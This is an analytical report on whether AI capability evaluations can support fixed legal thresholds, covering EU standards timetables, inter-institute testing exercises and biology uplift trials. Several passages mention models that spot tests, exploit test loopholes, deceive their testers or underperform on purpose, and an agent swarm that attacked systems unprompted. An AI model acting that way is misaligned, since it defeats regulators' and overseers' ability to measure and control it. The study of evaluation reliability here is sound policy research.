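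In 2024 Apollo described testing language models for dangerous capabilities as a very young field. One of its reasons was a quick series of records on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. Google announced a record for its Gemini Ultra model, using a new way of combining the model's answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 still did better than Gemini under a different method, which took a majority vote over 32 sampled answers. Days after Google's announcement, Microsoft beat the record with another prompting technique. If a law had set a threshold between those scores, whether a model crossed it would have depended on how the testers prompted it.

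Apollo uses aviation to illustrate its three stages, not as a timetable for evaluation. It dates aviation's nascent stage to the beginning of the twentieth century, the maturing stage to roughly 1920–1950 and the mature stage to after 1960. If evaluation was nascent in 2024 and matured at aviation's pace, it would not be ready for law before the mid-2050s. Evaluation will probably mature at a different pace, because evaluators can run thousands of tests in an afternoon and several teams can work on the same problem at once.

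Other differences could make evaluation slower. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum version of the essay *We need a science of evals* argued that a few variables, such as temperature, pressure and speed, capture most of what matters about an aircraft's flying conditions. People use language models in conditions that vary in many more ways, so a test covers a much smaller share of them. The reader also pointed out that biologists cannot offer limits as strict as those in physics, yet governments still make policy when biologists warn about a new coronavirus.

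Aviation supports that last point, since Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, more than thirty years before Apollo's date for a mature field. Legislators evidently regulated aircraft before the science had settled. Only rules that depend on a precise measurement have to wait, so Apollo's stages are more relevant to fixed capability thresholds than to AI law in general. A legislature can also meet part of Apollo's definition already by stating in a statute what follows from a score, although scientists have to establish what the score means.

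Apollo wants evaluators in a mature field to be able to answer questions that go well beyond a score, such as whether the chance of a bad outcome under normal use is below one in 10,000, and how accurately results on current systems predict results on future ones. A law that exempted low-scoring models from safeguards would need guarantees of this kind.

### Two editions of the International AI Safety Report

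The International AI Safety Report is the broadest statement of expert opinion on evaluations, but it gives no date by which tests will be reliable. Governments began the report after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and the UK AI Security Institute helped run its secretariat. The report makes no policy recommendations and does not represent the views of the governments involved.

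The 2025 edition, which Open Philanthropy quotes, described an "evaluation gap" in which a model could pass the current tests and still be unsafe. It also warned that companies were deploying models faster than anyone could evaluate their risks. A year later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

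The gap between test results and performance in practice can mislead a regulator in either direction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says the 2026 edition discusses the problems of narrow tests, test material in training data, and differences between testing and deployment. Contaminated questions can make a model look more capable than it is in practice, while a narrow test can miss what the model does with other tools and permissions. A regulator could not correct for both by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

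Bengio and colleagues thought AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. Any forecast about evaluations depends on which of these happens. Evaluators would have years to check their tests against real outcomes if progress plateaued, but an acceleration could make a test obsolete before two laboratories had compared their scores on it.

Two people who had worked in the national institutes published warnings in 2026. Taylor, now head of Axiomatic AI, wrote that AI capabilities were growing rapidly while the capacity to check them was not. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, expected experts to keep disagreeing about the most basic questions of AI safety until it was too late to change course. Irving was writing about the danger of superintelligent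 AI, not about thresholds in law. But if Irving is right, a legislature that waits for experts to agree on what a test of loss of control should measure may act too late for the law to help.

### Amodei's one to two years

In an essay of September 2026, Amodei asks AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Klain, 2026) quotes the essay's forecast about evaluations. Amodei argues that testing becomes harder as models improve, because a more intelligent model is better at deceiving its testers and can seem well behaved despite serious faults. In his view, developers would need a much broader range of evaluations and would have to check the results using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He writes that "a lot of progress" on this is possible in one to two years, or between September 2027 and September 2028.

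The essay's forecast is modest because it predicts progress but not readiness. The passage is mainly about whether a model has hidden faults, which is harder to test than whether it can break into a network. The essay also argues for slowing down, so the forecast presumably assumes that developers would spend the extra time on this work.

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what Amodei calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The danger could therefore arrive between March and September 2027, before the better evaluations or, at best, just as they start to appear.

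*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published two months later, outlined possible legislation that included risk assessment, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Amodei evidently does not think such laws must wait until the tests are good. This is consistent with the earlier forecast as long as the law requires developers to test and report but does not make release depend on a particular score.

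Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a horizon of a year or two for the related problem of working out, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI safe. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. This does not contradict Amodei on evaluations, since measuring hacking ability is much easier. For loss of control, though, measuring the risk is close to the problem Lifland describes. Cotra wrote in September 2026 that there were no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

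### Surveys and prediction markets

Expert surveys could in principle replace these scattered remarks, but the answers would depend heavily on the wording. Open Philanthropy cites a 2023 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could fully automate all tasks by 2048, based on the median answer. When the question was about all occupations, which sounds similar, the median answer was 72 years later, in 2120.

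A survey on when evaluations will be "reliable" would have the same problem. Respondents would need a question that names a danger and a standard, such as whether three laboratories following one written procedure will get hacking scores within four points of each other by the end of 2028. The other conditions of readiness would need separate questions.

Prediction markets use more precise wording, because traders need to know what counts as an answer. Open Philanthropy cites a market on whether an AI would score above 85% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, before 2028. Models scored under 2% when the benchmark appeared, and OpenAI's o3 had reached 25% by early 2025. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared its hardest tier saturated in September 2026. An agency could use a market like this to forecast when a test will saturate and decide when to order a replacement,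 but the forecast would not show whether the test was valid.

### Whether investment can close the gap

Optimists can point to benchmarks that went from a call for proposals to official use in little more than a year. Open Philanthropy put out an earlier call for benchmarks in November 2023, and by early 2025 the British and American safety institutes had used some of the resulting tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before those models were released. Much of the remaining work also requires no scientific breakthrough. Evaluators could write more questions, keep some of them private, repeat the runs and report how much effort they put into testing.

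Apollo named the shortfall in a later essay, *The Evals Gap*. Open Philanthropy lists the essay among useful work on evaluations and describes it as arguing that existing tests cannot robustly measure capabilities. More money would clearly increase the number and quality of tests, but it is less obvious that it would produce an upper bound on what a model can do.

Since nobody can rule out better elicitation in future, a law could rely on a probability instead of certainty. Evaluators might spend $1 million on elicitation, measure how the score rises with spending, and estimate the score at ten or a hundred times that amount. If the upper end of the estimate's 95% interval passed the legal threshold, the law would treat the model as above it. This works only if scores rise predictably with spending. If they don't, the interval will be so wide that it includes the threshold for nearly every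 capable model, though the regulator would at least learn not to rely on low scores.

Those who expect the gap to widen argue that, as models improve, each new test takes longer to write and stays useful for less time. METR spent months preparing research tasks that would take a person about eight hours, and Painter reported in February 2025 that language models were already doing roughly as well as people did in their first two hours. Painter thought models might soon saturate even tests of that difficulty. Testing whether models can do work that takes a person weeks would require still longer tasks, and evaluators would need to find skilled people willing to attempt them for comparison.

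Painter was particularly worried about "inability arguments", in which a developer defends a model as safe because it has failed the tests. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reports that METR's Lawrence Chan thinks AI companies implicitly rely on low benchmark scores to argue that their models are safe. Painter's prediction came true for biology within the year. Bengio and colleagues write that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make weapons.

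This counts against a fixed legal capability threshold if the rule exempts low-scoring models. A rule that imposes safeguards on high-scoring models can still work, as it can when a test is saturated. The more serious problem for both kinds of rule, which harder questions cannot fix, is a model that recognises a test and does badly on purpose. Its low score would exempt it from duties that should apply to it.

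Optimists reply that nobody has yet tried to close the gap with anything like the money that goes into building models. That is fair, and it means the record so far cannot show that investment would fail. But the record does show that model development is ahead of evaluation. LAB-Bench went from new funding to official use in little more than a year, and over the same period models caught up with people in two-fifths of its categories.

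### Whether fixed thresholds are the wrong aim

Some researchers would not build a law around capability scores even if the tests improved. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how governments could pause AI development, argues that evaluations are unsuitable as the main trigger because they can only look for dangers that somebody has thought of. It argues instead for a training-compute threshold, which would cover every large model, including those with unforeseen dangers. Officials would use broad capability tests to help decide when to change that threshold.

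The objection is strong against clearing a model because of a low score, but much weaker against adding a duty when a model scores high on a known danger. A regulator who finds that a model can help a novice make a weapon has good reason to require safeguards, even if the test would have missed some other threat. A compute threshold covers unknown dangers only in models large enough to cross it.

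Another option is to keep the benchmarks but drop the fixed value. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI by performance no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly compares a model with others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. Nobody has to amend a number in such a definition when scores rise, and evaluators can change the benchmarks as they saturate. But like the EU's term "high-impact capabilities", it only ranks models against one another.

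Painter suggested triggers that do not depend on tests, such as measures of how people use a model or reports of incidents. Usage is an attractive measure for automated AI research because a company that hands a large part of its research to AI agents has shown that they can do the work, and underperforming on a test would not hide that. Incident reports come only after something has gone wrong, so they suit frequent, minor failures much better than a biological attack, where the first incident might be the catastrophe that the law was meant to prevent.

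Cotra argues that outside evaluators should produce far more evidence, through open-ended investigations, before they try to verify developers' safety claims, as many people want them to. Cotra finds the claims about loss of control too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. Evaluators should also publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that competitors could copy methods that work, scientists outside the industry could join the discussion, and the public could judge which evaluators are any good.

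In September, Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the Trump administration was using a largely secret framework to evaluate which frontier models companies could release. Outsiders cannot tell whether secret tests give consistent results across laboratories or predict harm, so they cannot say how close the government is to a workable threshold. Officials have a reason for some secrecy, because published questions can end up in training data, but they could still publish error rates and elicitation methods.

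An investigation of the kind Cotra describes ends in a judgement about one company, and a developer could not know beforehand which duties would follow. Much of the appeal of fixed thresholds is that developers would know this in advance. Legislators could begin with investigations and adopt thresholds later, since several years of published investigations would give them a better basis for choosing a number than they have now.

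*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some dangers, and that calls for better evidence helped delay rules on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. It concludes that regulation should first help people identify and study the risks. This is a good argument against putting off all regulation until evaluations mature, but it does not justify putting a poorly supported score into statute. It fits better with a duty to run evaluations and publish the results, which would also show how often laboratories disagree.

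## The timetables of standards bodies and how well they have been kept

Few evaluators will name a year when AI evaluations could support fixed capability thresholds in law, but standards bodies publish dates for their drafts and votes. Those dates can be read as forecasts and checked against what happened. The record matters for legal thresholds because legislators usually set a requirement and leave the test method to a technical standard, as EU law does for toys and lifts. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard written at the European Commission's request, is also presumed to comply with the law.

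### How a standard is made

Two partnerships write most formal AI standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work worldwide, and the committees CEN and CENELEC do the same job in Europe. National standards bodies send experts to all four, and a text goes through much the same stages everywhere:

1. National members vote on whether to start the project, usually over 12 weeks at ISO and IEC.
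2. Experts write drafts and revise them until they broadly agree. This stage has no natural length.
3. In the enquiry, every national member comments and votes on the draft over 12 weeks.
4. Members hold a final yes-or-no vote over about eight weeks, which they can skip if the enquiry went well.
5. The body publishes the standard, normally within a few weeks.

ISO lets a committee choose a schedule of 18, 24 or 36 months for the whole project. In Europe, the European Commission adds a step at the start and another at the end. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, the process begins with a formal request from the Commission. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes a review after the standard is published. If the Commission finds that the standard accurately reflects the law, it puts a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of compliance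 applies only after that.

The two later votes take about 20 weeks in total, so a project that runs for years spends most of that time in drafting. For the first AI Act standard, for example, CEN and CENELEC took about 29 months after the Commission's request to get a draft to enquiry, then less than 12 months to get the standard into the Official Journal.

### The standards for high-risk AI

That standard belongs to a set for "high-risk" AI systems, the AI Act's term for AI that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, for example in hiring or policing. General-purpose models have separate rules, but the set is still the closest precedent for a standard on dangerous capabilities, because the law and the institutions are the same and the subject was also new to its drafters.

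By December 2022, the European Commission was consulting on a draft request, *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2022). It adopted the request on 22 May 2023. The official German text, *Durchführungsbeschluss der Kommission vom 22.5.2023 über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), gave CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025, a little over 23 months. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the AI Act at the time, so their experts began writing standards for a law whose wording could change. When the Act entered into force in August 2024, the experts had nine months left.

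In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC told the Commission that the work was significantly delayed. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, had observed that year that committees often struggled to agree even on which projects to start and what they should cover. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that by April 2025 CEN and CENELEC thought they would probably finish in 2026.

Two months later, the European Commission replaced the request. The *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), dated 23 June, set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, 69 days away, and asked for progress reports every three months instead of every six. The new date seems unlikely to have been a forecast, since the people doing the work had already said publicly that they would need until the following year.

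That September, the standards committee explained the delay to EU governments in slides that the Council of the European Union circulated as *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The committee said that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, that building consensus took time, and that public interest had brought in many experts who had never drafted a standard before. The slides give the second deadline as August 2026, a year later than the decision does. Measured against that later date, the first standard would have been on time.

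In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed up the development of standards. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and members would skip the final vote on any standard that did well at enquiry, leaving comments from the enquiry for the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The law firm CMS reported that several committee members feared this would undermine consensus.

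The first standard covers quality management, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October, when the reference appeared in the Official Journal. The risk management standard is much further behind. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* shows that the draft was due to go to enquiry by 12 February 2025 but went on 7 May 2026, and it forecasts publication on 30 March 2027.

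| Source of the date | Forecast or deadline | Outcome | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, May 2023 | All requested standards by 30 April 2025 | First standard on 30 July 2026 | 15 for the first, more for the rest |
| Project plan for risk management | Draft at enquiry by 12 February 2025 | 7 May 2026 | 15 |
| Commission, June 2025 | All requested standards by 31 August 2025 | First standard on 30 July 2026 | 11 for the first, more for the rest |
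| Standards committee, September 2025 | First standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026 | 30 July 2026 | 0 |
| CEN and CENELEC boards, October 2025 | Key standards by the fourth quarter of 2026 | Risk management now forecast for 30 March 2027 | 3, if the forecast holds |
| CEN-CENELEC, mid-2026 | Official Journal reference for the first standard later in 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 0 |

The last row comes from CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Like the committee's correct forecast of September 2025, it concerned a standard that was already well advanced. The forecasts that failed covered a whole set of standards or a draft that the experts had yet to agree on. Any date given today for a standard on dangerous capabilities resembles the forecasts that failed, because Europe has not started on one.

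The standards bodies are only partly responsible for the error. The Commission chose the dates in the two requests, and a deadline can speed up work even if nobody expects to meet it. But CEN and CENELEC accepted the first request, and their own later estimate of 2026 was still too optimistic for finishing the whole set.

### How the delay changed the law

The AI Act's duties on high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI built into regulated products. Without standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves what the Act's general requirements meant. The European Commission cited the lack of harmonised standards as one reason for proposing the Digital Omnibus on AI, and its proposal tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support.

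The final law uses calendar dates instead. Under the European Parliament's *AI Act* timetable, the first group of duties starts on 2 December 2027 and the second on 2 August 2028, 16 and 12 months later than originally planned. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first group would have taken effect. Besides standards, the recitals in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) mention delays in setting up national authorities and the system for assessing compliance as causes of the postponement.

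The new date leaves little margin and may also be missed. If CEN and CENELEC publish the risk management standard on 30 March 2027, companies will have eight months to apply it before December, minus the time the Commission takes to review it, which was two and a half months for the quality management standard. Another delay as long as the one before the enquiry would push publication into June 2028, after the first duties have begun. That is a pessimistic case, because late stages usually slip less than drafting does.

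Legislators who set a capability threshold would face the same choice. If the duty takes effect only once a test is agreed, every delay in the committee leaves dangerous models without the safeguards that the law was meant to require. Developers may have to comply with a fixed start date before anyone has settled how to measure the capability. The EU faced this problem with its rules for high-risk AI and postponed the date on which they would apply.

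### What the documents on AI testing standardise

A standard can define terms such as "robustness", specify how to run a test and report the result, or set a pass mark. Only a pass mark would give legislators a threshold to adopt, and none of the main documents on AI testing contains one for dangerous capabilities.

| Document | Status | What it covers | What it standardises |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Published in 2022 | AI in general | Vocabulary |
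| CEN-CENELEC overview of AI Act standards | In draft | High-risk systems | Vocabulary |
| EN 18286 on quality management | Published in July 2026 | High-risk systems | Procedure |
| prEN 18228 on risk management | Forecast for March 2027 | High-risk systems | Procedure |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 on testing | Published in 2025 | AI in general | Procedure |
| CAISI and NIST guidance on benchmark evaluations | Draft of January 2026 | Language models | Procedure, voluntary |
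| Frontier Model Forum report on capability assessments | Published in 2025 | The most advanced models | Industry practice, with no formal standing |

The risk management draft comes closest to addressing how much risk is acceptable. It requires AI providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". California similarly lets developers choose their own thresholds. The Commission's second request had called for "objectively verifiable criteria" and testing procedures where applicable, so a lack of demand for measurable requirements does not fully explain why the draft sets no number.

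The omission is defensible because one standard has to cover both systems that sort job applicants and systems that help run a power grid, and no single level of risk would suit both. A standard for one dangerous capability would be narrower, which should make a number easier to set. But the experts would still have to agree on how much help with a weapon is too much, which is partly a political judgement that a technical committee could reasonably refuse to make.

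The documents that deal directly with advanced models are mostly about how to do evaluations properly. CAISI and NIST's draft covers choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST's statistical report on evaluations helps with the analysis. Together they could make two laboratories' scores much easier to compare. The Frontier Model Forum's report describes how AI companies assess their models against their own frameworks, so it leaves the companies to set the thresholds.

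ISO and IEC are working on further parts of their testing series, which also cover methods. One is on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 is a technical specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard, so ISO and IEC can publish it before practice has settled. This makes it useful to testing laboratories but a weak basis for a ban.

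National measurement institutes such as NIST could help laboratories get consistent results, since they routinely compare instruments. France's counterpart, the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), has certified companies' processes for developing and evaluating AI since 2021, and it belongs to the French institute for AI evaluation founded in 2025. Its certificate covers how a company works and sets no limit on what a model can do. A measurement institute can supply a reference sample with a known lead concentration so that laboratories testing toys can check their equipment, but nobody has a reference model with a known ability to help a novice make a weapon.

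Formal work on European standards for general-purpose AI models has not begun. As of October 2026, the European Commission had not requested any, according to the European Parliament's research service. The Commission points providers to its Code of Practice instead, but following the code does not give them the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

### A base-rate estimate

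Suppose the Commission asked for a standard on testing one dangerous capability in December 2026. The quality management standard gives a first estimate of how long the work would take:

- The planned time, from 22 May 2023 to 30 April 2025, was 23.3 months.
- The actual time, from 22 May 2023 to 30 July 2026, was 38.3 months.
- The work therefore took 38.3 / 23.3 = 1.64 times as long as planned.

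The risk management standard will have taken 46.3 months, twice as long as planned, if it meets its current forecast. The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products, took less time. The European Commission requested the Act's standards on 3 February 2025 in its *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025). Its *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first one to 18 November 2026, 21.5 months later.

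A pass mark could come sooner if the experts can set it in the same standard as the test procedure. They might be able to do this for a skill that laboratories already measure fairly well, such as some kinds of hacking. For biological weapons, laboratories would probably have to use the procedure for a while and compare the scores with better evidence of harm before anyone could defend a pass mark. The last column of the table assumes that the pass mark needs a second standard, which is started when the first is published and takes just as long.

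| Pace | Months per standard | Procedure and pass mark together | Pass mark in a second standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Cyber Resilience Act standard | 21.5 | September 2028 | July 2030 |
| AI quality management | 38.3 | February 2030 | April 2033 |
| AI risk management, as forecast | 46.3 | October 2030 | August 2034 |

All of these dates are somewhat early because no request exists yet. The first AI request took more than five months to go from the December 2022 draft to adoption. Adding half a year moves the middle row to about August 2030 for a single standard and October 2033 for two. The Commission's review before it publishes a reference in the Official Journal would add a few more months.

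Three cases are a small sample, and two of them are the first standard finished from a larger set, which almost always takes less time than the set's average. For the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC had to cover ten subjects, and only one had a harmonised standard by 21 October 2026. The median subject had therefore already taken more than 41 months. Work that began in December 2026 and took 41 months would end in May 2030, so even a single combined standard would probably arrive later than the middle row of the table suggests.

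The arithmetic also assumes that the committee will produce a pass mark at all. The standards behind these figures are about procedure, and the risk management draft expressly avoids setting acceptable levels. A second standard might well take four years and still leave developers to choose and justify a threshold. The early 2030s seem a reasonable central estimate for a pass mark from the European standards system, with a substantial chance that the system never produces one.

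### Whether urgency would make it faster

Standards for evaluating frontier models could arrive faster than those for quality management because evaluation attracts far more money and attention. Governments have created institutes for it, AI companies run evaluations with every major release, and a failed test could matter to national security. NIST and CAISI can publish guidance without waiting for dozens of national bodies to vote. The Cyber Resilience Act also shows that the European system can produce a first standard in under two years, perhaps because security engineers had decades of earlier work to draw on.

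Money would help most with the research a committee needs before it can agree on a procedure, such as trials with human volunteers and having several laboratories repeat the same evaluation. If that research were finished before the request, the committee could spend much less time drafting, and the Cyber Resilience Act's pace would be a fair comparison.

Attention can hinder a standards committee as well as help it. The high-risk standards had a legal deadline approaching and what CEN-CENELEC called the widest participation in European AI standardisation so far, but the committee counted the influx of inexperienced experts among its difficulties. The newsletter adamleonsmith also listed consensus-building in an unusually large and diverse committee among the causes of delay. A pass mark for frontier models would draw even more interest, and the companies it could keep off the market would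 have strong reasons to contest the number. The main procedural shortcut CEN and CENELEC found, skipping the final vote, saves only about two months.

A government that needs a test quickly would do better to avoid the standards committees. The Commission could add a benchmark to the AI Act's classification rules by delegated act, and a legislature could tell an agency to choose a test. The AI Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of compliance as standards, when a standards body fails to deliver in time. For general-purpose models, the Commission must first request a standard. If it made a request in December 2026 and allowed the same 23 months as before, it could not write specifications until November 2028 unless CEN and CENELEC refused the request or delivered something inadequate sooner. When the high-risk standards were late, however,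 the Commission proposed that Parliament and the Council postpone the duties.

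## Experiments on how reliable capability evaluations are

Some of the research a standards committee would need before agreeing on a pass mark already exists. National institutes have tested the same model and compared their scores, researchers have had novices do laboratory work with and without AI, and several people have checked how precisely METR can measure what AI agents can do. Agreement between laboratories looks like the easiest of the four conditions of readiness to meet.

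### The same test in different laboratories

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on benchmarks including GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet their GSM8K scores differed by more than five percentage points, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The teams shared their code, read through the logs together and found that their programs extracted the model's final answer in different ways and set different limits on the length of its output. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 94.8% in Britain and 96.4% in the United States.

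Debugging could not close the gap on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, because the institutes had chosen to write different prompts for it. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time refining its instructions and got 82.7. The British and American margins of error were under half a point, so chance explains little of the difference between their scores. The model would have crossed a legal threshold of 80 in the American test but not in the British or Singaporean ones.

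Tests for dangerous abilities leave more room for such differences, because the model works through many steps with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise in which nine members of the same international network studied this. The EU's AI Office, which would have to use such results under the AI Act, was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The testers gave two unnamed models, E and F, tasks from two sets of hacking exercises, Cybench and the easier Intercode, and changed one setting at a time.

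| Setting changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Prompt | On Intercode, Model E fell from 67.5% to 62.0% and Model F from 56.5% to 50.8% with the least helpful prompt |
| Tools | Removing a tool lowered scores slightly. Without the Python tool, Model F used 120 times as much text on Intercode |
| Temperature (randomness of the output) | Model E did worse at high settings and Model F hardly changed |
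| Text budget | Gains levelled off before 1 million tokens, or pieces of text. Raising the limit from 2.5 to 5 million added almost nothing |
| Repeat attempts | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off |

When Seah and colleagues analysed the pooled results, temperature was the only setting that had a significant effect, and only for Model E. The choice of benchmark mattered far more. With its standard prompt, Model E solved 67.5% of the Intercode tasks and 10.5% of the Cybench tasks. But an effect too small to be significant in a pooled analysis can still matter near a legal threshold. The prompt that lowered Model E's score by 5.5 points would have moved it from above a 65% threshold to below it.

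Scores also depend on how repeated attempts are counted. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but failed them on others, and Model E did the same on 39. A statute that averaged the attempts would give these models much lower scores than one that counted a task as solved after a single success. The written procedure should specify which method to use, based on the harm in question. For hacking, counting a single success probably reflects the danger better, since an attacker can usually try again. For a model that a company trusts with unsupervised work, the average is more informative.

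The exercise shows how settings change a score, but it gives much less evidence on whether nine laboratories working separately would agree. It used two models that solved only about a tenth of Cybench, and stronger models may respond differently to extra text or better tools. Results from one format may also not carry over to another. One part of the exercise tested whether models behave safely when faced with fraud and leaked data. The British institute UK AISI reported that the highest pass rate for any language in that part was about 57%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise that used ordinary conversation. The models and questions had also changed, so the format explains only some of that drop.

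Still, most of the disagreement so far has had an identifiable cause that a detailed protocol could remove. The protocol would have to fix the prompt, the tools, the text limits, the number of attempts and the program that reads the answers. This is tedious but doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. However, a fixed prompt may suit one model and handicap another, so two laboratories could get the same score for a model and both understate what it can do.

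### Biology scores and work at the bench

Agreement on a score is of little use if the score does not predict harm. Reviews of benchmarks can show where evidence for that link is missing, as the review of 445 articles did for language-model tests in general. In October 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an external study of safety benchmarks and systemic risk, one of six on how to assess models under the AI Act. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) describes a similar review of how far biosecurity tests are from an estimate of real risk. But reviews cannot supply the missing evidence, which requires observing people as they try to do the work.

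Two teams did so in biology, and both gave participants models including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. By then o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology questions and programming tasks to do on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of the novices, from non-scientific backgrounds, alternated between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47 could program, and each worked under one condition. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks for which the team had expert scores. Ten people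 answered most of the written questions, which is a small sample for drawing conclusions about novices in general, but the effect is large.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested in a real laboratory whether AI helps novices perform biology tasks. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience used harmless materials to work on tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

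Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference just missed statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. So the models helped a little, but far less than fourfold.

The trial had too few successes to measure the effect on the whole sequence precisely. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. If a law defined "real help" as doubling a novice's chance of success, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. This trial had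 less than a third of that number.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is the best available estimate for mid-2025 models, although they chose the method after seeing how few people had finished.

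Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report that the forecast success rate was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The forecasters overestimated both groups, but they were much further off about the benefit of AI, which they expected to more than double the success rate.

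One explanation is that laboratory skill has to be learned by hand. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Another is that novices do not know how to get good answers from AI models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models working alone often outscored novices using them. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI heavily did no better at growing cells than people who used it lightly.

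The models also gave a lot of bad advice. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks from the trial. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which a computer can do, and then assemble them. The original analysis recorded that 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right pieces. Many had also asked for wrong ones, and according to the notebooks, only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 succeeded. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56), which would make hands-on skill a smaller obstacle than it had seemed.

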